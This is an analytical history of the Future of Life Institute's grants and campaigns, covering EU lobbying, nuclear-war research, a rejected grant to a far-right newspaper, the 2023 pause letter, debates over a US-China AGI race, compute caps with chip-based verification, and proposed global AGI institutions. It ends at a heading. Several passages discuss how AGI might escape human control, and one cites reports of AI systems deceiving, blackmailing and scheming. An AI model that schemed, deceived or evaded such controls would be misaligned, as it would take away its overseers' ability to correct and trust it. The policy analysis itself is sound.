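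The Future Society grant was tiny by comparison, but it was the one that supported FLI's own lobbying. The AI Act was then a draft law, and FLI wanted it to cover general-purpose AI, systems like GPT-3 that can do many tasks. According to its *2022 Annual Report* (2023), FLI sent the European Commission recommendations on such systems in August 2021. Slovenia, which then held the rotating EU presidency, proposed to exclude them. In May 2022 France, which held the presidency next, proposed requirements for their developers instead. FLI describes its role in this change as "instrumental", though it was one of many groups lobbying on the law.

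Musk also gave FLI $4 million in 2021, according to VICE World News. That would be most of the $4.6 million in donations FLI received that year besides Buterin's tokens.

### The five grants of 2022

In its annual report FLI presented five grants as a selection from the year, worth $3.7 million together.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wise Ancestors | Conserving biodiversity through gene sequencing and stored biological samples, with Indigenous peoples as partners | $1,113,685 |
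| Foresight Institute | The Existential Hope project, which promotes positive visions of the future | $1,000,000 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | General research on existential risks | $1,000,000 |
| AI Policy Hub, Berkeley | Training graduate students to do research on AI policy | $450,000 |
| Hollywood, Health & Society, University of Southern California | Advising screenwriters on nuclear weapons, AI and hopeful futures | $170,000 |

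Only the Wise Ancestors grant matches a known payment in FLI's own 2022 tax return. The donor-advised fund probably paid the other four, as with most of the 2023 grants. The $2.95 million for Improve the News was larger than any of the five, but FLI left it out of the selection.

The Cambridge centre used its grant to create a five-year post for a new director, Matthew Connelly, who was to start in July 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Grants* page credits FLI's support with making it possible to recruit him. The centre's work that year ranged from extreme climate change and volcanic eruptions to nuclear risk and AI. The Berkeley grant was the only one of the five devoted to AI policy. Together with the Future Society grant, it brings FLI's identifiable spending on organisations for AI policy work to $570,000 over two years, about 6% of roughly $10 million in direct grants that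 can be identified. (The untraced $180.9 million of 2022 could change that share, if any of it paid for actual work.)

FLI was also still encouraging people to imagine a good future with AGI. In 2022 it ran a worldbuilding contest with $100,000 in prizes, and 144 teams from 44 countries described how the world might reach a hopeful 2045. The rules required that this world have strong AI and no major wars or catastrophes, so contestants could not describe a future in which humanity had decided not to build AGI.

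### Research on nuclear war

FLI's largest single call for research in this period was about nuclear weapons, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had renewed fears of their use. The call opened in autumn 2022 and offered at least $3 million. The *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022) listed typical awards of $100,000 to $500,000.

Most of the work concerned nuclear winter, the theory that burning cities would send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. That August, FLI had given its yearly Future of Life Award to eight people who discovered or popularised the idea. In its newsletter, FLI claimed that their efforts convinced Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to end the nuclear arms race. In its annual report, it said only that both leaders credited the discovery with helping to end it. Either way, FLI was betting that leaders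 act more cautiously once they understand that a weapon would also devastate the country that used it.

Selection worked much as it had in 2018, with short summaries due by 15 November 2022 and full proposals by 19 February 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear War Research* page, reviewers ranked proposals by expected scientific impact per dollar, and universities could add no more than 15% for overheads. FLI wanted studies of the effects of nuclear war rather than ways to prevent it.

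It funded ten projects, which between them follow a nuclear war from the choice of targets to the food supply:

- **Targets.** One team would build open-source software for assembling war scenarios from lists of targets and arsenals, with a public version for journalists and others. Another would complete a list of military targets in NATO countries, Russia and Russia's allies, and compare the effects of striking those with the effects of striking cities.
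- **Fire and smoke.** Two projects would model how burning cities produce smoke and how high it rises. One of them would add types of smoke particle that earlier studies had left out, and which forest fires can produce in more than ten times the quantity of soot.
- **Climate and ozone.** One team would run a more detailed climate model to check earlier results, and would include a war in eastern Europe with as few as ten Hiroshima-sized bombs. Another would study whether chlorine and bromine from burning plastics and insulation could create a worldwide ozone hole.
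- **Food and living things.** Four projects would estimate the damage to crops, fisheries and plankton. One of these would correct a weakness in existing crop models, which scientists built mainly to study warming and drought and which therefore handle frost and waterlogged soil badly.

One of the food projects extends earlier work in which the same team estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. None of the ten project descriptions mentions China, although it also has nuclear weapons.

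FLI designed the call before the pause letter, but full proposals arrived only a month before it, so FLI probably made the awards afterwards.

### The Nya Dagbladet affair

In August 2022 Tegmark signed a letter of intent to give $100,000 to Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish online newspaper. His brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the paper, and it carried episodes of Shapiro's podcast. According to VICE World News, Tegmark promised in the letter that FLI would pay once the paper had registered a nonprofit foundation to receive the money. The paper registered one in October, with its senior editors as the board.

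Nya Dagbladet is on the far right. VICE World News reported that it had published Holocaust revisionism and promoted ethnopluralism, the racist ideology that ethnic groups should live apart. Before the 2022 Swedish election, one of its editors urged readers to support the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group.

FLI told the foundation in November that it would not give the grant, and never paid anything. On 15 December Expo, a Swedish anti-racist organisation that publishes journalism, asked FLI about the proposal. Expo's reporters had obtained the letter through a public records request to the authorities that handled the foundation's registration. Expo published its story on 13 January 2023, and FLI responded at length five days later in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023).

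FLI explained that it approves grants in seven steps. It receives a proposal, vets it, decides that it intends to fund it and tells the applicant. After that, it investigates the applicant further, sends a binding contract and pays. Nya Dagbladet passed the first four steps and failed the fifth, when FLI found that the newspaper had endorsed ethnopluralism. FLI therefore objected to press reports that it had "offered" a grant, because it uses "offer" to mean a contract. But most people would say the newspaper had an offer, since it had a signed letter from FLI's president that named a sum and a condition for payment, and it met the condition.

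According to FLI, its first check classed Nya Dagbladet as right of centre and critical of the establishment. FLI liked that it was one of the few Swedish newspapers to oppose stationing nuclear weapons in the country. It added that the newspaper played down its extremism, and that people use labels such as "far right" so freely that FLI had learned to doubt them. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the endorsement of ethnopluralism that changed FLI's mind was in the newspaper itself, and someone who read Swedish could probably have found it in August.

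Tegmark denied any nepotism. He told VICE World News that the paper had never paid his brother and that none of the grant would have gone to his brother. No evidence contradicts this. But FLI had a policy of not accepting unsolicited applications, and it did not explain in its statement how a small fringe newspaper came to apply.

The affair exposed a weakness in how FLI made direct grants. In its nuclear war grant competition, a screening panel and then outside experts reviewed applicants before FLI made any commitment. But FLI's president gave Nya Dagbladet a written commitment before anyone had looked closely at what it published. A later check did catch the problem, and FLI rejected the newspaper a month before any journalist called. FLI promised to collect more information about unfamiliar organisations, their staff and their history before taking a proposal further, and to use outside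 reviewers "in appropriate cases".

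## The pause letter and the argument against racing China, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 FLI asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and none did. Over the next two and a half years its leaders developed a broader argument that neither the United States nor China can gain by racing to AGI, so each should hold back until someone knows how to control it. People with the competition-first view answer that China would carry on alone. Who is right depends largely on how likely AGI is to escape control, and on whether each country could check that the other had stopped.

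### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit whether the labs followed them. FLI also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

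FLI was thinking of a race between companies. It described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI added that the labs would probably like a pause but felt pressure from competitors to continue, and that this pressure would ease if all of them committed publicly. FLI had relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily in the Asilomar Principles of 2017, but now it wanted governments to step in if they didn't.

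FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, and the heads of several nonprofits. Bengio and Russell both signed, as did Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Within days FLI counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and its website now shows 31,810 signatures. The letter leaked before FLI was ready to publish it, and some early signatures were fakes added maliciously.

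When Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. No lab paused. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was describing OpenAI's own schedule, though, and nobody outside the company could verify it. In July Musk launched a company, xAI, to build AGI.

FLI had not expected to resolve much in six months, but it hoped the letter would create political will for regulation. It pointed out that UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, had already used the letter to urge governments to act faster on AI ethics.

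FLI did not mention China in the letter, but in the FAQs it responded to the fear that a pause would let other countries catch up. It wrote that nobody "wins" by building systems that may be uncontrollable, and that six months was too short to catch up. It was probably right about the six months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that a Chinese model, Yi-Large, seemed to reach GPT-4's level more than a year after GPT-4 came out. But that argument only works for a short pause. To defend a longer one, FLI had to show that no country would gain from winning the race.

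### The case for getting there first

Aschenbrenner's essay, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, is one of the fullest statements of the competition-first view. He first argues that superintelligence would be decisive militarily, because a country that had it would in effect employ billions of automated scientists and engineers and could complete a century of weapons development in less than a decade. He compares this advantage to that of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

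Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find its submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles before launch. He also fears that a dictator with superintelligence could never be overthrown, because robots that always obey would replace the soldiers and police who might have changed sides.

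He also sees safety as a reason to lead. If two countries are nearly level, each risks falling behind if it stops to check its systems. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety research and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead could not. Once it was clear that the US would win, it would offer China a deal. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs, and in return would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

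Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) quotes his proposal for a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits with countries that support it, growing until its adversaries are better off joining than competing. Amodei calls this an "entente" and hopes it could lead to an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand.

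Both plans need a substantial lead, and the US may not have one. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be wider, but it would have to be much wider to reach the two years Aschenbrenner wants. A narrow gap also means the US would lose more by stopping alone. In 2023 FLI could say that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

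### Whether anyone can control AGI

In his reply to Amodei, Tegmark argues that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. His research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, and he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will solve the control problem in time if companies keep scaling up quickly. Much of the existing work trains chatbots not to say harmful things. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views, which would not change what he wants. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and thinks research on controlling such combinations has barely begun.

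FLI's Anthony Aguirre goes further about superintelligence in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where he compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. He asks readers to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster than they do. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of control theory that says, roughly, that a controller needs as many adjustable settings as the thing it controls has ways of behaving.

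Aguirre thinks this "approaches a mathematical fact", but he concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than real mathematics and that someone might still build a general system with provable safety properties. His comparisons make a good case that people could not check each decision a superintelligence made. They are weaker evidence that nobody could build one whose goals reliably matched people's, though he is right that no known method achieves this.

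In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei rejects the claim that disaster is the default outcome. He argues that people who expect AI to seize power have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof. Their theory assumes an AI that single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas his company's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing. But he also reports deception, blackmail and scheming by AI systems, and calls the danger real and hard to address. He would start with limited rules and accept much stronger ones if clearer evidence of imminent danger appeared.

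Tegmark wants the company to prove safety first, as makers of other dangerous products must. Regulators expect a jet engine's chance of failing to be below 0.0001% per hour of use, and he would require a similar limit for AGI. A forum user called Noosphere89 commented on his post with a plan to train AI on large amounts of data about human values before it is clever enough to fool its trainers. Tegmark objected that the plan contained no proofs or numerical limits on risk. Noosphere89 answered that nobody knows how to prove what such a complex system will never do, and that several imperfect safeguards together might be enough.

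Each standard has a serious drawback. If Amodei waits for clear evidence of danger, the evidence could arrive when the system is already out of control. If nobody can calculate a failure rate for a general AI system, Tegmark's rule would ban AGI indefinitely, even if it were safe. Since Amodei accepts that control is unsolved, he and Tegmark disagree mainly about how likely a disaster is and how much risk is acceptable.

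### What the winner would get

Tegmark calls the competition for AGI a "suicide race" because he thinks the United States and China would both lose massively if either built it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but the first government to build AGI would lose power to the machine along with everyone else.

Aguirre adds an argument that applies even if AGI is perfectly obedient. He thinks a race can end in only four ways:

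- The racers agree to stop, or someone else stops them.
- One side builds powerful AGI and uses it to stop the others.
- The racers destroy each other's ability to continue.
- Several of them continue, and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

To win, a country must prevent its rivals from building AGI later, and Aguirre sees no peaceful way to do that. The rivals, some of which have nuclear weapons, would foresee losing their power for good. They might begin by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories, and he thinks this would probably end in a catastrophic war.

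Aschenbrenner agrees that countries would have a tremendous incentive to strike first. He expects a clear American lead to reduce that danger, because China would realise it could not win and would negotiate. Aguirre expects China to attack before the lead became permanent. The closest precedent, the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, fits neither prediction well. The Soviet Union built its own bomb in those years without attacking or accepting American proposals for international control. That supports Aguirre's point that being first is not enough, but a superintelligent AI might give the leader far less reason to tolerate a rival.

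Aguirre does think racers can recognize the danger and stop. He credits the discovery of nuclear winter with helping to end the nuclear arms race, as FLI had in 2022, because it showed leaders that theirs, too, was a suicide race. According to the *Keep the Future Human* website, he announced another essay in 2025, *Control Inversion*, to argue that superintelligent AI would absorb power rather than grant it.

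Tegmark also says that countries would give up very little by not building AGI. He wants them to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. He thinks AGI would add little to this for now, and that a safe version would be worth waiting a couple of decades for.

Commenters pointed out that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so his advice came close to "build AI safely". It is easy to show that a program for predicting protein shapes is controllable, but much harder to show this for a general assistant, which many customers want. Aguirre's definition is more useful. He worries about systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and would allow strong systems that lack at least one of the three. But he admits that a very general and capable system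 may be easy to make autonomous.

### What China's leaders want

Tegmark thinks restraint can begin without a treaty. Replying to comments on his post, he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party has no interest in letting a Chinese company build something that would remove the party from power, and that the US government has the same reason to stop American companies. Each would therefore ban uncontrollable AGI at home out of self-interest, and both would then want to stop everyone else from building it. He compares this to drug and aircraft safety, where countries adopted their own rules first and later coordinated them.

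He wrote that such bans were lacking because leaders in both countries had not yet understood the danger, and he blamed wishful thinking and a well-funded disinformation campaign. He also wrote that China's leaders seemed more worried about existential risk from AI than Western leaders, but Noosphere89 considered the evidence for this weak.

Another commenter thought that leaders might accept some risk of losing control rather than let the other side dominate them. A government could also impose strict rules on consumer products while its military secretly worked on AGI. This is a good objection, because the Communist Party's wish to stay in power could lead it to avoid AGI if it expected to lose control of it, or to build AGI if it expected to lose to the US without it.

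A commenter called Akash asked Tegmark what the US should do if strong evidence showed that China was racing and would not cooperate. Tegmark repeated that each country would stop out of self-interest, but did not say what he would do if China did not stop.

Aschenbrenner assumes that China will make an all-out effort once its leaders grasp what AGI could do. In the decade before 2024, China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire US has, so it might build larger data centres than the US. He expects it to steal whatever American algorithms it lacks. He concedes that the Chinese Communist Party might instead see AI as a threat and regulate it heavily, but he would not count on it.

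Aguirre accuses companies of using China as an excuse to avoid regulation. His example is Meta, which argued both that America must cement its lead in AI and that Meta's most powerful models should be released openly. Anyone, including America's rivals, can download such models. That casts doubt on Meta's motives, but it doesn't show what China would do.

### Checking that the other side has stopped

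In Aguirre's plan, the US and China would each decide not to build superintelligence and then sign an agreement that both could verify. He would limit computing power, because governments can count and locate hardware much more easily than software. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

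His proposal measures computing power in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. It has two levels:

| | Total computation | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report to a regulator | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Hard cap | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

The total includes training a model and running it. When Aguirre published the plan in March 2025, nobody had trained a system with as much as 10²⁷ FLOP. By his rough conversion, a speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second takes about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so the speed cap would allow about 100,000. A system running at the speed cap would reach the total cap in a little under four months. Both caps are starting values that governments could adjust.

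The chips would help to enforce the limits. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key to sign messages that nobody else could forge. An inspector could then work out where a chip is by timing its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. Manufacturers could limit the size of a cluster by restricting which other chips each chip can connect to. They could also make each chip stop after a set amount of work unless it receives a new licence, and require several governments to sign that licence.

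Aschenbrenner thinks any such agreement would break down because "breakout" is too easy. If a few months' lead would be decisive, a country that cheated in secret could win everything, and each side would fear that the other was about to cheat. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of weapons, so neither could have gained much by hiding a few hundred more.

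This objection is strongest if a cheat needs little hardware. A country would struggle to hide 100,000 advanced chips and their power supply, but could easily hide a few hundred. Aguirre recognises that the number of chips needed will fall. One study he cites found that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold every year. If the most powerful systems follow the same trend, a developer would need only about a hundredth as much computation after five years. One of Tegmark's commenters expected that dangerous systems would eventually run on home computers, and that governments would have to confiscate them to enforce a ban.

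China's own chip industry is a further problem. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip was only two to three times worse value than a comparable Nvidia chip. Western governments could require locks on chips from Nvidia and TSMC, but only China could put them on Huawei's, so the plan works only if China cooperates. Aguirre seems to accept this, since he writes that attempts to stop major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record.

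He presents the caps as a way to gain time. They would probably not prevent AGI unless set quite low, and they might become irrelevant as methods improve. He would therefore also require licences for powerful systems and make developers liable for any harm from the most dangerous ones, even without proof of fault. Individual countries could adopt those rules without waiting for a treaty.

### An illustration in numbers

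A simple model shows how the disagreements about control and verification fit together. The numbers in it are made up.

Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If neither races, both score zero. If at least one races, there is a probability q of a disaster in which each country loses D. If there is no disaster, the winner gains W and the loser loses L. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

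If the rival holds back, a country that races can expect to score (1 − q)W − qD, so holding back is better when qD > (1 − q)W. With W = L = 10 and D = 100, that is true whenever q is above 10/110, or about 9%. The table gives a country's expected score on either side of that threshold.

| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival holds back | +4.5 | −12 |
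| It holds back, its rival races | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |

At a 5% risk of disaster, racing is better whatever the rival does, even though both countries would do better if neither raced. At 20%, a country should race only if its rival does, because the rival's racing already exposes both to disaster and joining in at least gives a chance of winning. A commenter on Tegmark's post similarly argued that the US might sensibly race even at a high risk of disaster if it was confident China would race regardless.

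This is why verification matters so much. At q = 20%, a country should hold back if it is more than 40% sure that its rival is doing the same. If it thinks losing would be five times as bad (L = 50), perhaps because it fears a permanent dictatorship, it needs to be more than 67% sure.

The threshold also depends on how bad the disaster would be. If D is 1,000, a risk of about 1% is enough to make racing alone a mistake. Noosphere89 put Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 5–25%, a range that includes the 9% threshold in the first example.

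The model leaves out Tegmark's claim that both sides would cut corners on safety in a close race. Suppose one racer creates a 20% risk of disaster and two create a 30% risk. With L back at 10, a country facing a racing rival would score −30 if it raced and −28 if it held back, so it should hold back even without an agreement, as Tegmark expects. But this is true only if the second racer adds a lot of risk. If the risk rose only to 25%, racing would still be better.

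### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 FLI launched a much shorter appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Unlike the pause letter, it sets no end date. It is narrower than Aguirre's plan because it covers superintelligence but not AGI.

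FLI's statement leaves out the difficult questions about China. It does not mention other countries, explain how anyone would verify a ban, or specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus. These omissions probably made it easier for people with very different politics to sign. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's press release, lists among the signatories Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. (FLI's website now dates the release to March 2026.) In the release, Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures.

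The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The number of signatories is uncertain. FLI's page of open letters shows 134,015, while a copy of the statement's own website shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The counts may differ only because the lower one is older.

FLI published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. In it, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Tegmark claimed in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% is everyone except the 5% who supported the current unregulated development of AI. Someone who wants more regulation may still want the US to develop superintelligence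 before China, so the 64% is better evidence of support for FLI's position.

Tegmark also criticised people who work on AI safety. He wrote that they had increasingly split into two camps, one of which wanted to race to superintelligence "safely". The forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* quotes him and concludes that this camp had most of the money and influence in effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work.

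### Governments in late 2026

Britain has moved some way towards FLI's position. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, reports that on 30 November Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the US and China, to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This list does not include a ban on superintelligence or a cap on computing power.

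FLI's older campaign for limits on weapons has support from more governments. In September 2026 six governments cosponsored a forum in New York with FLI and other organisations, where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding autonomous weapons agreement to begin in November. FLI's plan for AGI depends above all on the US and China, and the British proposal does not yet commit either country to anything.

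## Grants on China, global institutions and concentrated power, 2023 to 2025

After the pause letter, FLI began to fund research on how the United States and China might avoid an AGI race and on how to enforce limits on AI. It supported five doctoral students working on US-China AI governance, paid $90,000 in total for six designs of global institutions, and put $1 million into chips that could prove how their owners use them. It gave several times as much to technical research groups, a professional association, a think tank and a project to help publishers charge AI companies for data.

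| Programme | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to organisations, 2023 | 16 | $8.6 million |
| Grants to organisations, 2024 | 6 | $4.2 million |
| AI-driven concentration of power | 13 | Budget of up to $4 million |
| US–China fellowships | 5 | About $1.05 million over five years, plus tuition |
| Chips that can prove compliance | 5 | $1 million |
| AI and development goals | 10 | $150,000 |
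| Designs for global institutions | 6 | $90,000 |

### Grants to organisations

The 16 grants of 2023 were the first that FLI made after the letter. FAR AI and the Alignment Research Center, which both do technical research on making AI safe, received $3.3 million between them, or 38% of the total. So FLI continued to pay for the kind of work it had supported since 2015, even while it was asking companies to stop training larger models. (In July 2024 FLI announced another 16 grants, which were much smaller and went to different people.)

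The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists six grants to organisations for the following year.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | General support | $1,850,000 |
| Federation of American Scientists | An 18-month project on AI and global risk | $1,500,000 |
| The Elders | A project on "long-view leadership" | $294,160 |
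| Encode | General support | $250,000 |
| Tarbell | Grants to journalists who report on harms from AI | $150,000 |
| University of Virginia | Anton Korinek's research on the economics of transformative AI | $109,564 |

The first two received 81% of the money. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a new nonprofit that promotes research and policy. It wants AI systems to be "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", which is close to Tegmark's demand that companies prove a system is safe before they build it.

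The Federation of American Scientists, which scientists founded in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, used its grant to bring together security and technology experts to study how AI affects nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity. Of the six grants, this one has the most to do with rivalry between states. But it concerns the dangers that AI adds to existing military competition, and FLI's description does not mention an agreement to stop developing AGI.

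Two of the smaller grants went to The Elders and Encode, both partners in FLI's campaigns. The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, published an open letter with FLI in 2024 urging governments to act on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Nearly 4,000 people signed it. Encode, which organises young people to press for AI regulation, joined FLI's campaign to ban deepfakes. FLI states on its grants page that it funds collaborations "in direct support of FLI internal projects".

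None of the six recipients works mainly on China. The list does not include the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university group that has studied the US–China race, though FLI may have funded it in another year.

### The US–China fellowships

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) posted a new fellowship on 9 September 2024 for doctoral students who study AI governance between the United States and China, according to its *Archives*. A month later, Amodei published the essay that provoked Tegmark's fullest argument against racing China. FLI had written in 2023 that nobody "wins" by building uncontrollable AI, but it was funding research on US–China cooperation before it had set out its case against a race in detail.

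The Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* page asks for research on reducing risk in relations between the two countries. One subject is what global governance could do about a race in which countries cut corners on safety. FLI suggests studying how great powers have cooperated over other technologies. It cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that contact between scientists in different countries strongly affected whether the US shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals. If AI is similar, meetings between American and Chinese researchers could matter even when their governments have little contact.

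FLI also wants to know which features of AI make an agreement easier or harder. It cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that countries are unlikely to agree on arms control for military AI because military systems will probably look just like civilian ones. An inspector can see whether a missile silo is empty, but a data centre training a medical system looks much like one training a system to plan attacks. Aguirre's cap on computing power would avoid part of this problem because it would cover every large system, whatever its purpose. Countries would also be harder to persuade, since each would have to give up large civilian systems along with military ones.

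Students can instead study how much the two countries already cooperate and where they could do more. They might compare how each government manages AI risks, or ask whether informal norms, technical standards, treaties or new institutions would suit the two countries best. FLI also suggests studying what other countries could do to reduce the danger. It cites Allan Dafoe for the list of possible institutions, and had funded his group in 2018 to study Chinese AI policy and how to verify agreements.

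Fellows don't have to share FLI's opinions. A fellow could conclude that the US and China will never agree on limits, as Vaynman and Volpe nearly do for military AI, and still be doing the research FLI asked for.

The terms match those of the technical PhD fellowships. FLI chose three fellows for 2025: Kayla Blomquist at Oxford, John Ferguson at Cambridge and Ruofei Wang at the University of Southern Denmark. For 2026 it added Kristy Loke at King's College London and Oskar Galeev at Johns Hopkins. Only Galeev is at an American university, and none of the five is at a Chinese one.

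A notice at the University of Vienna calls the award the "Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship" in US–China AI governance, but his name no longer appears on FLI's page. The last round closed on 21 November 2025. FLI then paused the programme along with its technical fellowships and has not said whether or when it will reopen. No other programme on FLI's grants page is devoted to China.

### Designs for global institutions

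FLI had started funding ideas about international control some months earlier. In February 2024, *Realising Aspirational Futures* (Jones, 2024) announced a call for designs of institutions that could govern advanced AI. Applicants had to explain how their institution would keep the world stable with no AGI projects, with one, or with several under supervision. FLI considered a world stable if careful risk assessments, rather than competition between companies, determined how fast AI developed.

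Jones defined AGI as a system that outperforms human experts across a wide range of non-physical tasks. But the full call, which the grants website Granted AI reproduces, required the system to outperform every human at such tasks, a level that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, classes as superintelligence. So the designs were meant for much more powerful AI than the name AGI suggests.

In the call, FLI gives a reason to consider having no AGI projects, one, or several. It says there should be none until someone can show that an AGI will not take control from humanity or cause a catastrophe. On a single project, FLI repeats Aguirre's point that a perfectly obedient AGI would give its operator so much power that other governments might try to destroy it. But FLI draws a different lesson from this than he did in *Keep the Future Human*, suggesting that the great powers could build the system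 together, or that a new global institution could take it over as soon as it exists. With several AGIs, countries would need to maintain a delicate balance of power.

FLI asked applicants how to catch cheating, whether Vanuatu should have as many votes as Japan, and what would persuade the major powers that they weren't giving up too much sovereignty. It wrote that unless somebody explains how global governance of AGI could work, people will assume it is impossible.

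Applications closed on 1 April 2024, outside experts reviewed them, and the winners had until 13 September to finish their papers. Each winner received $15,000 to spend as they liked. FLI ran the call alongside another on AI and development goals, and the two calls drew 130 entrants from 39 countries (Future of Life Institute, 2024). More than 100 of them applied to the development goals call, so FLI chose its six institutional designs from fewer than 30.

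| Researcher | Design |
|---|---|
| Justin Bullock, University of Washington | A global agency, led by the US, the EU and China together with leading companies, to control a single AGI |
| Haydn Belfield, Cambridge | An inspection agency, and a "CERN for AI" that would train the most powerful models in one place |
| Joel Christoph, European University Institute | A UN organisation that would ban unauthorised AGI and then build one jointly |
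| Joshua Tan, Metagov and Oxford | A network of publicly funded laboratories that would develop several safe AGIs |
| José Villalobos Ruiz, Institute for Law & AI | A treaty prohibiting misaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's |
| Katharina Zuegel, Forum on Information and Democracy | Certification for ethically made AGI, modelled on Fair Trade labels |

(CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund and run together.)

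Four of the six designs include building AGI, Zuegel's would certify it, and Villalobos Ruiz's would ban only misaligned AGI. FLI had invited designs for a world with no AGI, but none of the winners proposed simply prohibiting it. Villalobos Ruiz's treaty became milder in the paper he published with Matthijs Maas, which considers a framework convention, a type of treaty in which countries first agree on general principles and negotiate the detailed obligations later.

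Bullock's agency is the only one whose summary names China as a leader. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Global AGI Agency* (2024), the United Nations and the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, would host it together. Bullock's finished report, *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), compares AGI built as a "unitary agent", a single system that pursues its own goals, with AGI built as an "open agency", which divides the work among separate parts that people can inspect. He prefers the open agency because it should be easier to control, but he thinks a global agency in charge of one would face immense challenges.

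### Belfield's four institutions

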